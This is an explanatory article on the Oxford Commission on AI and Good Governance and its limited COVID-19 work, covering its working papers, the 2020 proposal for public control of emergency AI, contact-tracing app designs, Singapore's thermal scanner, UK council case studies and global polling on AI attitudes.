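# The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance on government AI in the COVID-19 pandemic

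## What the commission was and what it published on the pandemic

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (OxCAIGG) was an expert group at the University of Oxford that studied how governments buy and use artificial intelligence. The Oxford Internet Institute, the university's department for the social science of the internet, convened it in July 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. The commission closed in December 2021 with a final report, *AI in the Public Service*, which the commissioners signed jointly. It also issued seven working papers under their authors' names.

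The commission gave the pandemic as one of its reasons for existing, but none of its seven working papers is a study of contact tracing or health surveillance. Its published work on COVID-19 is limited to an opinion article from May 2020, passages in the first working paper, one example from Singapore in a 2021 paper, and brief remarks elsewhere. This record is easy to overstate because the commission's general advice on procurement (how a public body specifies, buys and contracts for a system) applies readily to the apps and prediction tools of 2020.

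### People, money and methods

Philip Howard, a scholar of technology and politics who then directed the Oxford Internet Institute, chaired the commission. Lisa-Maria Neudert, a doctoral researcher there, was its secretary. The launch announcement, *New Commission to Address AI and Good Governance in Public Policy* (2020), lists nine commissioners, including Howard. Tom Fletcher and Julian King came from diplomacy, and Howard Rosen and Weixing Shen from law. Wendy Hall is a computer scientist, Yuichiro Anzai advised the Japanese government on AI strategy, Safiya Noble studies how digital media bear on race and gender, and Joanna Shields ran BenevolentAI, a company that applies AI to drug discovery. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, had joined by the time of the final report. The report's biographies include no epidemiologist or public-health official, which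 limits the weight the commission's remarks on disease control can carry, though the absence is unsurprising for a body concerned with public administration in general.

The Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations initially funded the work. By the end, the commissioners also thanked the Adessium Foundation, Civitates and Luminate. A standard disclaimer in the publications says that the opinions in them are the commission's and not necessarily those of individual commissioners, the funders or the university. The commissioners put their collective name only to the final report, so the working papers are best read as the work of their individual authors.

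The commission said on its "About" page that it would hold briefings, "learning calls" and expert interviews, then publish policy papers on particular jurisdictions and one piece that would apply to democracies generally. It followed this plan fairly closely. According to the final report, it held eight expert calls with people from industry, civil society and the public sector, and four round tables at which commissioners met technical advisers. It also briefed senior policymakers and answered public agencies' calls for evidence. The commissioners did not record who took part in the calls or what each call was about, so evidence on any particular pandemic system has to come from the papers.

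### Why the pandemic mattered to the commission

The commission explained on the same ["About" page](#) that COVID-19 had prompted "a rapid influx of AI solutions" whose "suitability and legitimacy" were hard to assess.

A product is suitable if it does the job a health agency needs done, and legitimate if a government may lawfully and acceptably use it. A tracking system can meet one standard without the other, for example if it is accurate but breaks the law. Officials in the spring of 2020 had to judge both quickly, and many lacked the expertise to do so, as Neudert and Howard (2020) pointed out in *Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance*.

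In the launch announcement, Howard also worried about state power. He predicted that the pandemic would "supercharge the pressure for widespread surveillance", and argued that tracking apps, linked data sets and AI-driven health research should not endanger fundamental rights. The announcement sets out four formal goals for the commission, none of which mentions COVID-19. They concern the difficulties governments face in adopting AI, good practice in weighing risks and benefits, guidelines for public agencies, and steps to help departments evaluate and buy AI tools.

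Neither text names a product, a vendor or a government that had made a bad purchase. The influx is plausible, but the commission asserted it without counting it. In December 2021 the commissioners reprinted the paragraph from the "About" page almost unchanged in their final report, which mentions COVID-19 nowhere else. They changed what was described as unprecedented from the "mobilization of this field" to the "rapidity of implementation". The new wording makes a claim about how fast governments put systems to use, but the commissioners gave no figures to support it.

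### The working papers and opinion articles

The commissioners counted seven working papers and two opinion editorials. Readers could miscount the papers from their numbering, which jumps from 2020.1 to 2020.10 although the commissioners listed nothing in between. The final report is also in the numbering, as 2021.6.

Most of the commission's writing on the pandemic is in its first paper, which Neudert and Howard called a "thinkpiece" and published the day after the launch announcement. The next paper, *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020), analysed answers from 154,195 people in 142 countries to the World Risk Poll, a survey by Lloyd's Register Foundation and Gallup. Its introduction discusses COVID-19, but interviewers finished on 17 January 2020, so the answers cannot reflect anyone's experience of pandemic technology.

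Two papers followed in April 2021. *Practical Lessons for Government AI Projects* (Ramizo, 2021) combined a literature review with evidence from senior officials in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore. It is the clearest case of the commission gathering new testimony from people who run such projects. *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (Vogl, 2021) brought together existing research on British councils. The remaining three papers were Nanjala Nyabola's *Old Cracks, New Tech*, Yung Au's *Surveillance as a Service*, and *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* by Mark McFadden, Kate Jones, Emily Taylor and Georgia Osborn.

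| Number | Authors | Date | Subject | COVID-19 content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020.1 | Neudert and Howard | 28 July 2020 | Four principles for AI in public service | Passages in the foreword and conclusion; an entry in a chart of uses of AI |
| 2020.10 | Neudert and colleagues | 7 October 2020 | Public attitudes to AI | Remarks in the introduction |
| 2021.1 | Ramizo | 19 April 2021 | Smart-city and similar projects in Asia | One example: a thermal camera from Singapore's government technology agency |
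| 2021.2 | Vogl | April 2021 | AI in UK local authorities | No pandemic system among its five cases |
| 2021.3 | Nyabola | 2021 | AI, human rights and governance in Kenya | None in the commissioners' summary |
| 2021.4 | Au | 2021 | The European market in AI-assisted surveillance | None in the commissioners' summary |
| 2021.5 | McFadden, Jones, Taylor and Osborn | 2021 | Technical standards in the draft EU AI regulation | None in the commissioners' summary |

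Au's paper is about the companies that sell surveillance systems to governments. The commissioners' summary names three kinds of product: facial recognition, speech recognition, and systems that analyse or nudge behaviour. The paper's title could be misread as referring to health surveillance, which is the routine collection of data on who is ill and where.

The only piece wholly about AI and the pandemic is an opinion article on the technology news site TechCrunch, *AI can battle coronavirus, but privacy shouldn't be a casualty*, in which Howard and Neudert (2020) set out terms for using AI in the emergency. The commission's website carries an excerpt dated 26 May 2020, two months before the launch. The article is probably one of the two editorials the commissioners counted, but this is not certain because they named neither and counted from the launch onwards. It is unclear what the other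 editorial is. Howard's website lists several opinion pieces, including one that touches on coronavirus misinformation on social media, but does not label any of them as the commission's.

Howard and Aleksi Knuutila also worked with colleagues on a 2020 study of COVID-related misinformation on YouTube, which Neudert and colleagues cited. The Oxford Internet Institute published the study, and the commissioners did not include it in their list. It covers what people watched online rather than systems that governments bought.

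### Contact-tracing apps, decision support and the word "AI"

Neudert and Howard's chart of present and potential uses of AI has a separate entry for COVID-19, covering contact-tracing apps, risk and outbreak modelling, and lockdown enforcement. Developers can build all of these with little or no machine learning, the branch of AI in which software derives its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer.

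A contact-tracing app records encounters between phones and warns users who were near someone who later tests positive. Many of the apps of 2020 used Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Each phone broadcasts a random-looking identifier that changes every few minutes, so that strangers cannot easily track its owner. It also stores the identifiers it receives from other phones, along with the time and signal strength. Kathryn Waldron's *Will COVID-19 Claim Privacy Among Its Victims?*, published by the R Street Institute, similarly describes the Google and Apple system as using Bluetooth to log every device a phone has been near. In a centralised design, the phone of a user who tests positive uploads its log to the authorities' server, which works out who was nearby and alerts them. In a decentralised design, the phone uploads only the identifiers it has broadcast, or the keys that generate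 them, and every other phone downloads that list and checks it against its own log.

A central server can show health officials how infections pass between users, which helps them adjust the system, but it also gives them a partial map of who met whom. That map creates a risk of function creep, the use of data for purposes beyond the one for which a government introduced the system. Matching on phones avoids creating the map but leaves officials with much less data for judging whether the app works. An app can use Bluetooth to detect nearby phones and still send the resulting logs to a central server. VentureBeat, a technology news site, did not separate these two steps when it reported that privacy advocates preferred Bluetooth because it was a decentralised way of sharing information.

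The warning itself can come from simple arithmetic. A typical rule computes

score = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …

where each t is the number of minutes that two phones spent in a given band of signal strength, and each w is the weight that the health authority assigns to that band. Stronger signals suggest shorter distances and so count for more. Suppose the weights are 1 for close contact and 0.5 for middling distance, with a threshold of 15. Ten minutes close by and twelve at middling distance give a score of 16, and the app sends a warning. People chose those weights and that threshold; the app did not learn them. A developer can add machine learning, for instance to estimate distance from a signal that walls, pockets and bodies distort, but the app runs without it.

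Much outbreak modelling is similar in this respect. The classic epidemic model divides a population of N people into those susceptible to infection (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). New infections occur at the rate βSI/N and recoveries at the rate γI, where β describes how easily the disease spreads and γ how quickly people recover. The number of people infected rises while βS/N is greater than γ. Modellers fit β and γ to case counts and can lower β to represent a lockdown. The model's structure comes from epidemiological theory, although some teams have combined it with machine learning.

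The commission counted such systems as AI because its writers used the term broadly. Neudert and Howard grouped together "AI, machine learning and other advanced algorithmic systems", and Vogl classed matching records across data sets as a form of AI, a description that might barely fit an app comparing two lists of identifiers. This broad usage does little harm when judging whether a government should answer for its software, but it does more when judging whether AI worked in the pandemic, since a contact-tracing app that fails because few people install it is not evidence about machine learning.

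Machine learning is more often used in decision support, which is software that scores, ranks or predicts to inform an official's or clinician's decision. A developer typically fits a model to the features and outcomes of past cases and applies it to new ones, and a person then decides what to do with the result. Vogl's examples include tools that rank rented properties for inspection and tools that estimate risk in children's social care. In health care, Neudert and Howard listed patient triage and predictive analytics for hospital management, both of which matter when beds run short. A buyer needs to know which cases the developer trained the tool on and whether its scores are accurate for local patients. A contact-tracing app's rule is usually simple enough to publish, and the dispute is more often over who holds the log and who can switch the system off.

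## The 2020 case for public control of emergency AI

In May 2020, before the commission's launch, Howard and Neudert asked for public control of every AI system built to fight the coronavirus. In July, in the commission's first working paper, they set out four principles for agencies that design, buy, run and review public-sector AI of any kind. The May proposal is more radical. It is also easier to test, because legislators in several countries were working on the same problem in the same weeks.

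### The pact of May 2020

The article's two authors began with the sensitivity of the data, calling information about people's health and whereabouts "as personal as it gets" in a passage the Oxford Internet Institute reproduced on one of its websites. They thought the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation was perhaps the most advanced safeguard available, but pointed out that governments can grant exceptions in a national emergency. Rules for the lawful and ethical use of AI were much less developed, and the authors doubted that regulators would write any special rules during the crisis.

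They therefore proposed, at a minimum, a pact under which every AI application developed for the health crisis would eventually become a public application. Public health researchers and public science agencies would hold its data, algorithms, inputs and outputs.

Howard and Neudert accepted that short-term privacy risks arguably matter less when people are dying. But they expected citizens to want their privacy and rights back once the virus was under control, and they set conditions to make that possible. People must be able to see how the apps work, the health data must go to medical researchers, and "we must be able to audit and disable tracking systems". Audits let outsiders check what a system does, and the power to disable it means the tracking can end when the emergency does. Sending the data to researchers addresses a separate worry that firms would use the pandemic as an excuse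 to take valuable data from the public.

They also conceded that "quick and dirty policymaking" cannot ensure good governance but "may be the best solution we have". A pact suits that view because it needs no legislature, but this also means nobody can enforce it. The wording also leaves the meaning of "held" unclear. Many emergency products were adapted from software that a company already sold. A public agency could own such a product outright, keep a copy, or only have the right to inspect it, and a supplier would charge very different prices for each.

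### Keeping the data or deleting it

The prediction about regulators was already wrong in Australia, where the *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* had become law eleven days before the date on the commission's excerpt of the article. The Act replaced an emergency determination on data from COVIDSafe, the national contact-tracing app. Anyone who used the data outside a short list of purposes, chiefly contact tracing, risked up to five years in prison. Employers who made staff install the app and shopkeepers who turned customers away for not having it risked the same penalty.

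Australia also gave legal force to something close to "audit and disable". The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2020), said it could assess the system on its own initiative and compel its operators to produce documents. Once the health minister declared the end of the data period, the administrator had to stop collecting data, withdraw the app and delete everything in the central store. The law met only part of the pact's demands, because it covered one app and did not address who owned algorithms, but it was reasonably careful for a law made quickly.

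The prediction was more accurate in Britain. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights drafted a bill for the planned National Health Service (NHS) app, which Doughty Street Chambers, a barristers' set, analysed in *An Act for the App*. The bill would have required officials to delete the data as soon as possible and to review every 21 days whether they still needed digital tracing. It would also have created a dedicated human rights commissioner. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told the committee that existing data protection law made a bill unnecessary. In written evidence (COV117), the campaign groups Open Rights Group, Article 19 and Index on Censorship disagreed, arguing that general data protection rules leave room for differing levels of protection because they were not written for this situation.

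Both texts conflict with the pact on what should happen to the data. Howard and Neudert wanted researchers to hold it. Australia's Parliament required its deletion, and the only statistic it expressly let the administrator compile was the total number of registrations. In Britain, the NHS had told the committee that it might use contact data for "associated research purposes", and Doughty Street Chambers read the bill's narrower list of purposes as a response to that evidence. Howard and Neudert worried mostly about firms keeping the data they collected and treated public research as a safe destination, but the parliamentarians saw a risk of function creep in public research too.

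The parliamentarians have the better case on contact logs. A record of who met whom is hard to anonymise and stays sensitive whoever holds it, and keeping it fits poorly with the promise that people will get their privacy back. However, deleting the logs destroys evidence that researchers could use to judge whether the app worked.

The pact is much more convincing for tools that predict illness. *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation* (Leslie, 2020) discusses a review by Wynants and colleagues of 31 prediction models from 27 early studies of COVID-19. The reviewers judged the models to be at high risk of bias. Many developers had trained them on small groups of patients from a few places, so the models were likely to fit those patients too closely and do badly on others. The reviewers asked research teams to share well-documented patient data immediately, so that others could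 test the models and build better ones. A duty to hand data and algorithms to public researchers would have served that purpose. But one rule for "all AI applications" was probably too broad, since the best way to treat the data depends on the kind of system.

### The four principles

The July paper covers the wider subject of AI and good governance. Neudert and Howard used "good governance" to mean, at its simplest, that public agencies serve the public good efficiently, effectively and in a way they can sustain. They named four challenges that agencies must overcome before AI can contribute to it.

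They proposed inclusive design as the remedy for discrimination. An algorithm that sets credit limits, for example, may disadvantage women because lenders have historically favoured men. They said an agency should look for groups that its data sets omit or misrepresent, correct the data where necessary, hire developers from varied backgrounds and disciplines, and let the public see how the system is designed. They also said that guidance on bias was already widely available but developers rarely followed it well enough. If so, the problem is enforcement, and more guidelines of the kind the commission planned to write would not solve it.

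Checking the data would also miss some failures. Leslie describes a commercial risk tool in American health care whose designers used the cost of care to measure how ill patients were. Black patients often had poorer access to care, so their care cost less, and they tended to be far sicker than white patients with the same score. The cost records could still have been complete and accurate. An agency that rations hospital beds with such a tool needs to ask what the developers chose to predict, as well as whom the data describe.

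Neudert and Howard argued for informed procurement because many public buyers know little about what they are buying. They warned that consulting and IT firms could sell governments unsuitable technology, and that agencies could build inadequate products themselves. They wanted agencies to train their staff, weigh risks against benefits, and ask whether a product is lawful and solves the problem. In their view, agencies should not buy a product until they fully understand where the data came from, what the model's outputs are and how the supplier is governed.

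Applied strictly, that last condition would have blocked many emergency purchases. Twelve of the studies in the review that Leslie discusses dealt with CT scans and did not clearly explain how the researchers had prepared the images. Without that information, even a hospital with well-trained staff could not have fully understood such a tool. Refusing to buy it may well be right, since an undocumented tool can harm patients. But the working paper gives no guidance on whether an emergency justifies a lower standard, or on which questions a buyer could safely leave until later.

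Once an agency has a system, purposeful implementation requires officials to allocate and train staff, fit the software to existing equipment and adapt how they make decisions. Neudert and Howard observed that agencies already used AI to sort job applications and rank emergency calls by urgency, often under human supervision. They found little guidance on when a system may act alone or what to do when an official disagrees with its output. They also found little evidence comparing AI-based decisions with human ones.

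Contact tracing raises the same question about human supervision. In a fully automated app, the phone calculates the risk and warns its owner if the result is high enough. Leslie objected that a short meeting in a closed, unventilated room can be a close contact even if it falls below the app's thresholds for distance and time. A human tracer can find this out by asking about the room. Singapore's TraceTogether app kept human tracers in the process, but its users had less privacy because the health authority held a database of their phone numbers and the law compelled people who fell ill to hand over their logs. Neudert and Howard asked when a human must be involved but did not propose a rule.

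The commission's recommendations on persistent accountability addressed opaque systems and harms that appear only in use. It said agencies should evaluate their systems regularly and require suppliers to make them auditable. Anyone operating a tool should understand its basic functions, and the government's own technical experts should understand it in more depth. Agencies and suppliers should disclose updates, major bug fixes and security breaches. The commission also wanted systems to show "at all times" how and why a model performed as it did, which is a demanding standard for complex models. Leslie noted that the common methods for explaining such models after the fact have an uneven record of accuracy.

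Regular review also does little for a system that a government uses once, so the important test comes before anyone receives a result. In an August interview for the Portulans Institute's *Better Governance for Disruptive Artificial Intelligence* (2020), commissioner Julian King brought up the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to set A-level grades after the pandemic stopped the exams. The write-up cites an Ada Lovelace Institute analysis, which found that Ofqual had developed the system mostly transparently but that its accuracy was poor.

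The principles are milder than the May article on ownership and on shutting systems down. They replace public control of algorithms with a suggestion that governments "could also consider encouraging open source practices", and they omit the power to disable a system. The change on ownership may reflect the principles' wider subject, as few people would want every public AI system to become public property. The missing power to disable systems is harder to explain. Safiya Noble, one of the commissioners, came closer to the May position in the commission's launch announcement, where she said it was not a foregone conclusion that any of these technologies "should persist indefinitely".

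### What the July paper claims about COVID-19

The working paper's chart of AI uses lists systems for COVID-19 but does not show which of them any government was using. In the conclusion, Neudert and Howard wrote that the pandemic had exposed weaknesses in governments' capacity to use new technology, and that officials were "ill-equipped to make good decisions" when the need for AI suddenly became urgent. They added that even the most advanced democracies had struggled to reconcile AI with national law and public expectations, while governments less concerned with privacy had used it against the virus "with some success".

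They named no pandemic systems in this passage and supported it with two references. For the claim about weak capacity, they cited their own TechCrunch opinion piece, in which they made the same assertion. They cited Leslie's essay for the claim that experts saw many opportunities while governments struggled to use AI. Leslie documents the opportunities at length, including BlueDot, a Canadian health-monitoring platform that warned of the outbreak nearly two weeks before the World Health Organization's announcement. Leslie wrote less about governments' struggles because the essay was for data scientists. Its nearest example is the rush to program symptom-checking chatbots by hand because the available data were not accurate enough to train them, which reflects a shortage of data more than a lack of official competence.

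The remark about "some success" has no reference of its own, and the authors did not define success. Leslie's essay contains some relevant evidence. China's health-code app, with roughly a billion users, controlled who could enter shops and public transport. A code could turn from green to red without explanation. This shows that the government could control people's movements with software, but not how many infections the app prevented. Taiwan linked its health insurance and immigration databases and followed quarantined travellers through their phones. South Korea combined camera footage, card payments and phone records to publish the movements of infected people. Leslie cites researchers who thought this had helped public health but blatantly compromised patients' privacy.

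Taiwan and South Korea are democracies, so these examples do not support a simple contrast between hesitant democracies and effective authoritarian states. Neudert and Howard drew a similar contrast when they wrote that democratic governments were "stuck" in slow policy processes while authoritarian regimes were already capitalising on AI. The evidence they had better supports the view that governments of both kinds collected intrusive data, but it does not separate the effect of collecting that data from the effects of border controls, testing or manual tracing.

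The Commission feared delay as well as haste. Howard's foreword describes governments as trapped in indecision and at risk of falling behind, and the report's conclusion describes them as already missing chances to solve problems that are "otherwise insoluble". But waiting harms a government only if the tool would have worked. The review in Leslie's essay, one of the report's two sources, suggests that many early prediction models were not ready for use, and a hospital that delayed using one of them probably lost very little.

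### Good governance in a hurry

Neudert and Howard ended their argument by asking what governments can do to ensure good governance when they need AI urgently. They left the question open in their paper, which set an agenda for eighteen months of research, but promised that the commission would provide a "rapid response" capacity to help officials at politically sensitive moments.

Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues had already argued, in *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, that a crisis calls for faster ethical review, not less. *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, a June 2020 summary by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists the minimum: a rapid exercise to anticipate risks, processes to ensure that systems behave as intended, and independent oversight that continues after deployment. The researchers expected these steps to bring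 benefits sooner because people would trust the technology more. That is plausible for a voluntary app, which needs willing users, but trust matters less for software that a hospital runs without its patients noticing.

Leslie added a requirement that the July principles lack: "sunset and retirement provisions" that confine tracking systems to the emergency. An expiry date eases the conflict between speed and care because officials can approve a system on incomplete evidence but must later justify keeping it. In Australia, the clauses repealing the special rules for COVIDSafe took effect on 14 November 2022, two and a half years after Parliament passed them.

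## What the later papers add on emergency use

Only one of the commission's later papers describes a government building an AI system for use against COVID-19. For that paper, Ramizo interviewed an official at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), who explained how its engineers had made a thermal camera. The other papers are less directly relevant to emergencies. They mostly describe ordinary public projects whose difficulties a crisis would make worse.

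### Singapore's thermal camera

The engineers joined one company's depth-sensing camera to another's thermal chip with a circuit board and 3D-printed the remaining parts. They then used deep learning to give the camera the functions they wanted. Ramizo offered the camera as an example of what officials can do when no affordable product on the market solves an unusual problem.

Ramizo did not name the device, but it was very probably SPOTON, a scanner with matching parts that GovTech (2020) described in a press release that September. According to the Singapore Government Developer Portal's *SPOTON* page, the deep learning detects human faces so that the scanner does not react to a hot drink. The scanner checks up to ten people at once and sounds an alarm if anyone's temperature exceeds 37.5°C. The AI therefore finds the face, an infrared sensor measures the heat, and people chose the threshold.

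OECD OPSI, an observatory of public-sector innovation, reports that development took five days. GovTech could work this quickly because it had hired its own experts long before the pandemic. It ran five centres specialising in areas of AI and data, and many of its staff had postgraduate technical degrees. An agency without engineers would have had to write a specification, find a supplier and trust the supplier's account of the product. Ramizo also reported that Malaysia had expanded its pool of data scientists from fewer than 100 in 2014 to about 14,000 in 2020, which suggests that governments need years to prepare.

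Ramizo gave no figures for the camera's accuracy or the number of infections it found. GovTech published an accuracy range of ±0.3–0.5°C for SPOTON, which it had verified in calibration tests with Singapore's National Metrology Centre. According to the developer portal, this range applies at 1.5 to 2 metres. An error of half a degree could let someone at 37.9°C through with a reading of 37.4°C, or set off the alarm for someone at 37.1°C with a reading of 37.6°C.

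Even a perfect thermometer would miss infected people who have no fever. Suppose 10,000 people pass a scanner, ten of them are infected, and five of those have a fever. If the scanner detects every fever and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would find five infected people, miss about five and stop roughly 100 people who are not infected. These numbers are invented, but an official would need the real ones to judge whether the scanner was worth having, and neither Ramizo nor GovTech supplied them.

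### Speed and Ramizo's own advice

Ramizo's general advice describes a slower process. In-house experts should first study whether a project is feasible, and officials should approve it only after a satisfactory pilot. They should then divide the work into stages, check the quality of each and assess the results once the system is running. Ramizo's caution is supported by a survey the paper cites, in which nearly half of government managers reported that almost a third of AI projects failed.

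GovTech seems to have mostly shortened these steps rather than skipping them, with what looks like a pilot followed by a limited deployment. It tried SPOTON in February 2020 at a food event that 32,000 people attended over two weekends. From April it worked with other agencies to install 50 units at places including the Supreme Court, mosques and a community isolation facility. GovTech reported the trial's attendance in its press release, but not how many alarms went off or how many were correct. Ramizo wanted officials to judge projects by improvements in people's lives or in the work of government, and an error range in degrees doesn't measure either.

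Staged deployment matters most when a new system replaces an old one. An official at the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, a government agency, told Ramizo that it ran extensive pilots because replacing an existing system was risky. If the AI fails after officials have dismantled the old system, the public loses the service. SPOTON carried little of this risk, since a building's staff could go back to handheld thermometers. A hospital that had replaced its usual triage with a scoring tool would be much worse off if the tool failed.

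Ramizo also warned about lock-in, and recommended that contracts require standard technologies that work with other companies' products. The most exposed projects are important ones with little money or expertise, which probably describes many pandemic purchases. GovTech avoided much of the problem by writing its own software and using off-the-shelf parts. It later licensed the software for free to four distributors, who would buy the hardware, assemble the scanners and set their own prices. This also fits Ramizo's advice that governments should usually not manufacture hardware themselves.

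Simpler technology may be the better choice in some emergencies. Ramizo described how officials in Jakarta chose free, open-source software over expensive AI sensors to find out which areas were flooding. The software mapped floods from residents' Twitter posts, and officials used the maps to direct their response. A city can copy this without a large team of engineers, but it depends on residents who have phones and are willing to report.

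Ramizo did not discuss when a government should withdraw an emergency system. The first version of SPOTON could detect missing face masks, and it automatically saved images of people with high readings for "archiving and analytics". GovTech was already planning a second version that would recognise poses and measure heart rate and blood oxygen. Each function may be reasonable in a pandemic, but together they give the operator more reasons to keep the scanner afterwards, which is how function creep often starts.

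### What a failed housing model shows about decision support

Vogl found no official record of how many British councils used AI. Researchers at Cardiff University had sent freedom of information requests to 423 councils, and other investigators had reached similar numbers. Vogl estimated from these that between a fifth and a quarter of councils used some form of AI as of 2020, but warned that the data were too limited to be definitive.

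The most useful case in Vogl's paper concerns houses in multiple occupation, rented homes shared by people from more than one household. Councils inspect them but do not know where they all are. The London Office of Data Analytics tested in a pilot whether a model could predict which properties inspectors should visit first, and the first phase failed.

Analysts struggled to match records across departments, which had recorded addresses inconsistently and without a unique number for each property. They also had too few examples. One borough knew of only thirty houses in multiple occupation, and if an analyst sets aside ten of those to test a model, each house the model misses lowers its measured detection rate by ten percentage points. Councils also hadn't collected data on properties that were definitely not in multiple occupation, because they saw no use for it. A model needs those cases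 too, since it learns to tell the two groups apart by comparing them.

The company that built the model also lacked detailed knowledge of the borough. Staff had supplied the data the company asked for, but the model did not do what they had hoped. Data scientists at one of the councils then built their own model. They asked the housing staff which variables mattered and which properties to use for training and testing, and got much better results. Inspectors combined the predictions with their own knowledge and with calls from residents and councillors. Vogl concluded that both the choice and the quality of the data had mattered.

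Vogl gave no accuracy figures for either model, and the second team had the advantage of learning from the first. Still, the explanation is convincing because it identifies specific mistakes that the council's staff could correct. Limited, local data also weakened the early COVID-19 prediction models that Leslie discussed. A hospital could reduce the risk by having its own clinicians check which patients a tool was trained on and whether its predictions made sense locally. That takes time, but much less than building a new tool.

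Vogl's second case complicates the call for researchers to pool their data quickly. Researchers studying children's social care tried to improve weak predictions by adding records from more councils. They found that councils interpreted the same data fields differently and had changed their practices over time, so the extra records added noise as well as information. Hospitals sharing patient data in a pandemic would face the same problem if they defined a severe case differently. Vogl recommended mandatory minimum data standards for councils. Such standards would help in an emergency only if they were already in place.

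Councils also appeared to be growing more dependent on large suppliers. Their spending on the Digital Marketplace, the government's online procurement service, rose from £1.3 million in 2012/13 to £143.6 million in 2019/20. Large companies' share of that spending grew from 25% in 2013/14 to 58% in 2019/20. These figures cover digital services of all kinds. Vogl cited a finding by the innovation charity Nesta that a public body that outsources a service may lose access to its own data or have to pay for it. In an emergency, either problem could delay the response by days.

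The two papers differ on how much of a supplier's algorithm a buyer needs to see. Ramizo, drawing on the GovTech interview, thought it might not be productive for governments to demand to see suppliers' algorithms, and wanted suppliers to justify the data they collect instead. Vogl wanted contracts to require suppliers to be open about how a model works, and described a council that built its own tools because staff could not explain a "black box" to anyone. GovTech can test a product thoroughly without seeing inside it, but few councils can. Vogl's position is also closer to the commission's earlier demand for auditable systems, and it is the safer rule for tools that affect how officials treat individuals.

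### Public trust before the pandemic

Neudert and colleagues analysed the commission's largest body of evidence, the World Risk Poll. Its interviewers asked whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Weighted by population, 40% of respondents worldwide said they would mostly help and 30% said they would mostly harm.

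| Region | Mostly harm (%) | Mostly help (%) | Do not know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and Caribbean | 49 | 26 | 6 |
| North America | 47 | 41 | 0 |
| Europe | 43 | 38 | 5 |
| Central Asia | 34 | 36 | 13 |
| Middle East | 33 | 38 | 10 |
| South Asia | 33 | 31 | 19 |
| Africa | 31 | 41 | 12 |
| Southeast Asia | 25 | 37 | 17 |
| East Asia | 11 | 59 | 18 |

In their introduction, Neudert and colleagues suggested that coronavirus apps that violate privacy might leave many citizens fearful of technology. That may be true, but the poll's interviews ended in January 2020, so they cannot show how the pandemic affected trust.

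The researchers weighted countries by population in the regional averages, so the East Asian figures mostly reflect China, where 9% expected harm and 59% expected help. They concluded that people in South and East Asia were much more likely to see AI as beneficial, but in their table slightly more South Asians expected harm than help.

Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) reported median response rates of 6% in Northern America and 7% in Northern and Western Europe, where interviewers worked mostly or entirely by telephone, and 80% in Central and Western Africa, where they visited people's homes. The pollsters adjusted the results for age, sex and, where they could, education or social status. People who distrust technology may also be less willing to answer a stranger's call, and these adjustments do not correct for that.

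Neudert and colleagues concluded that public agencies in many countries would struggle to persuade citizens that AI was worth the investment. The poll supports this only loosely, because the question did not mention government or health. Someone might expect robots to destroy jobs and still install a contact-tracing app. The results by occupation are more suggestive. Among executives and officials in business or government, 47% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. The people who decide to buy a system may therefore overestimate how much the public will welcome it.

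Lloyd's Register Foundation has continued the poll, and its *About the Poll* lists an edition published in 2026 with 143,459 interviews in 140 countries. Researchers could use later editions to look for changes in attitudes wherever the pollsters kept the same question, but they would have to separate the effect of the pandemic from that of other developments in AI in those years.

### Surveillance and Kenya

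*Surveillance as a Service* (Au, 2021), a study of European surveillance companies, has no findings on contact-tracing or temperature-tracking systems. These would have met the study's initial criteria, but Au left them out because the field was so large.

Some of what Au did study is still relevant to equipment like SPOTON. Noldus, a Dutch company, sells software that reads facial expressions, with an optional module that estimates heart rate from changes in blood volume under the skin. Noldus says its products are for research, not surveillance. More broadly, Au was concerned that journalists and campaigners, who are often short of money and data, do most of the work of uncovering abuses, and that sanctions tend to come after the harm. Emergency buyers would also struggle to uncover abuses, since they have even less time to investigate a supplier.

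*Old Cracks, New Tech* (Nyabola, 2021) includes one short passage on the pandemic. M-Shule, a Kenyan start-up, uses AI to adapt lessons to each pupil and delivers them by mobile phone. It completed a pilot in 15 schools in 2018, but school closures disrupted its wider launch, and it began sending pupils health and safety information instead. Nyabola did not report how many pupils received this information or whether it helped them. The example shows that a company can quickly find a new use for an existing channel, but no government bought the service and little of it depended on AI.

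Nyabola's criticism of a model for predicting HIV risk in rural Kenya and Uganda is more useful, although the paper does not apply it to COVID-19. The model's developers had treated being a young woman as a sign of high risk. Nyabola objected that this described the epidemic at one moment, and that other groups had been at higher risk in the past. A model trained on past infections can become inaccurate as a disease moves through a population. This is likely to be a bigger problem with a new virus, which can spread from one group to another within weeks.

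The paper also describes how Kenya began collecting biometric data for a national identity database in 2019, before it had a data protection law. The government threatened to deny services to people who did not register. Members of minority groups sued, and the government had to suspend the scheme and hurriedly pass a law. Kenya was not responding to a health emergency, but the case suggests that postponing legal safeguards does not always save time.

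### The final report and what followed

In December 2021 the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance turned this research into recommendations. It also reworded its four principles without explaining why. "Informed" procurement became "transparent", "purposeful" implementation became "informed", and accountability was no longer described as "persistent". The report's executive summary kept the original terms. The change matters for procurement because a council could publish every detail of a contract and still buy a model that nobody there understood, as the housing case suggests.

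The commissioners proposed two international bodies. The first would be a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research for governments. It would coordinate the review of research on AI in public services, identify points of consensus and help develop standards. This would help countries with few experts of their own. But the climate panel takes years to complete each major assessment, so a similar panel could help in an emergency mainly through work it had already finished.

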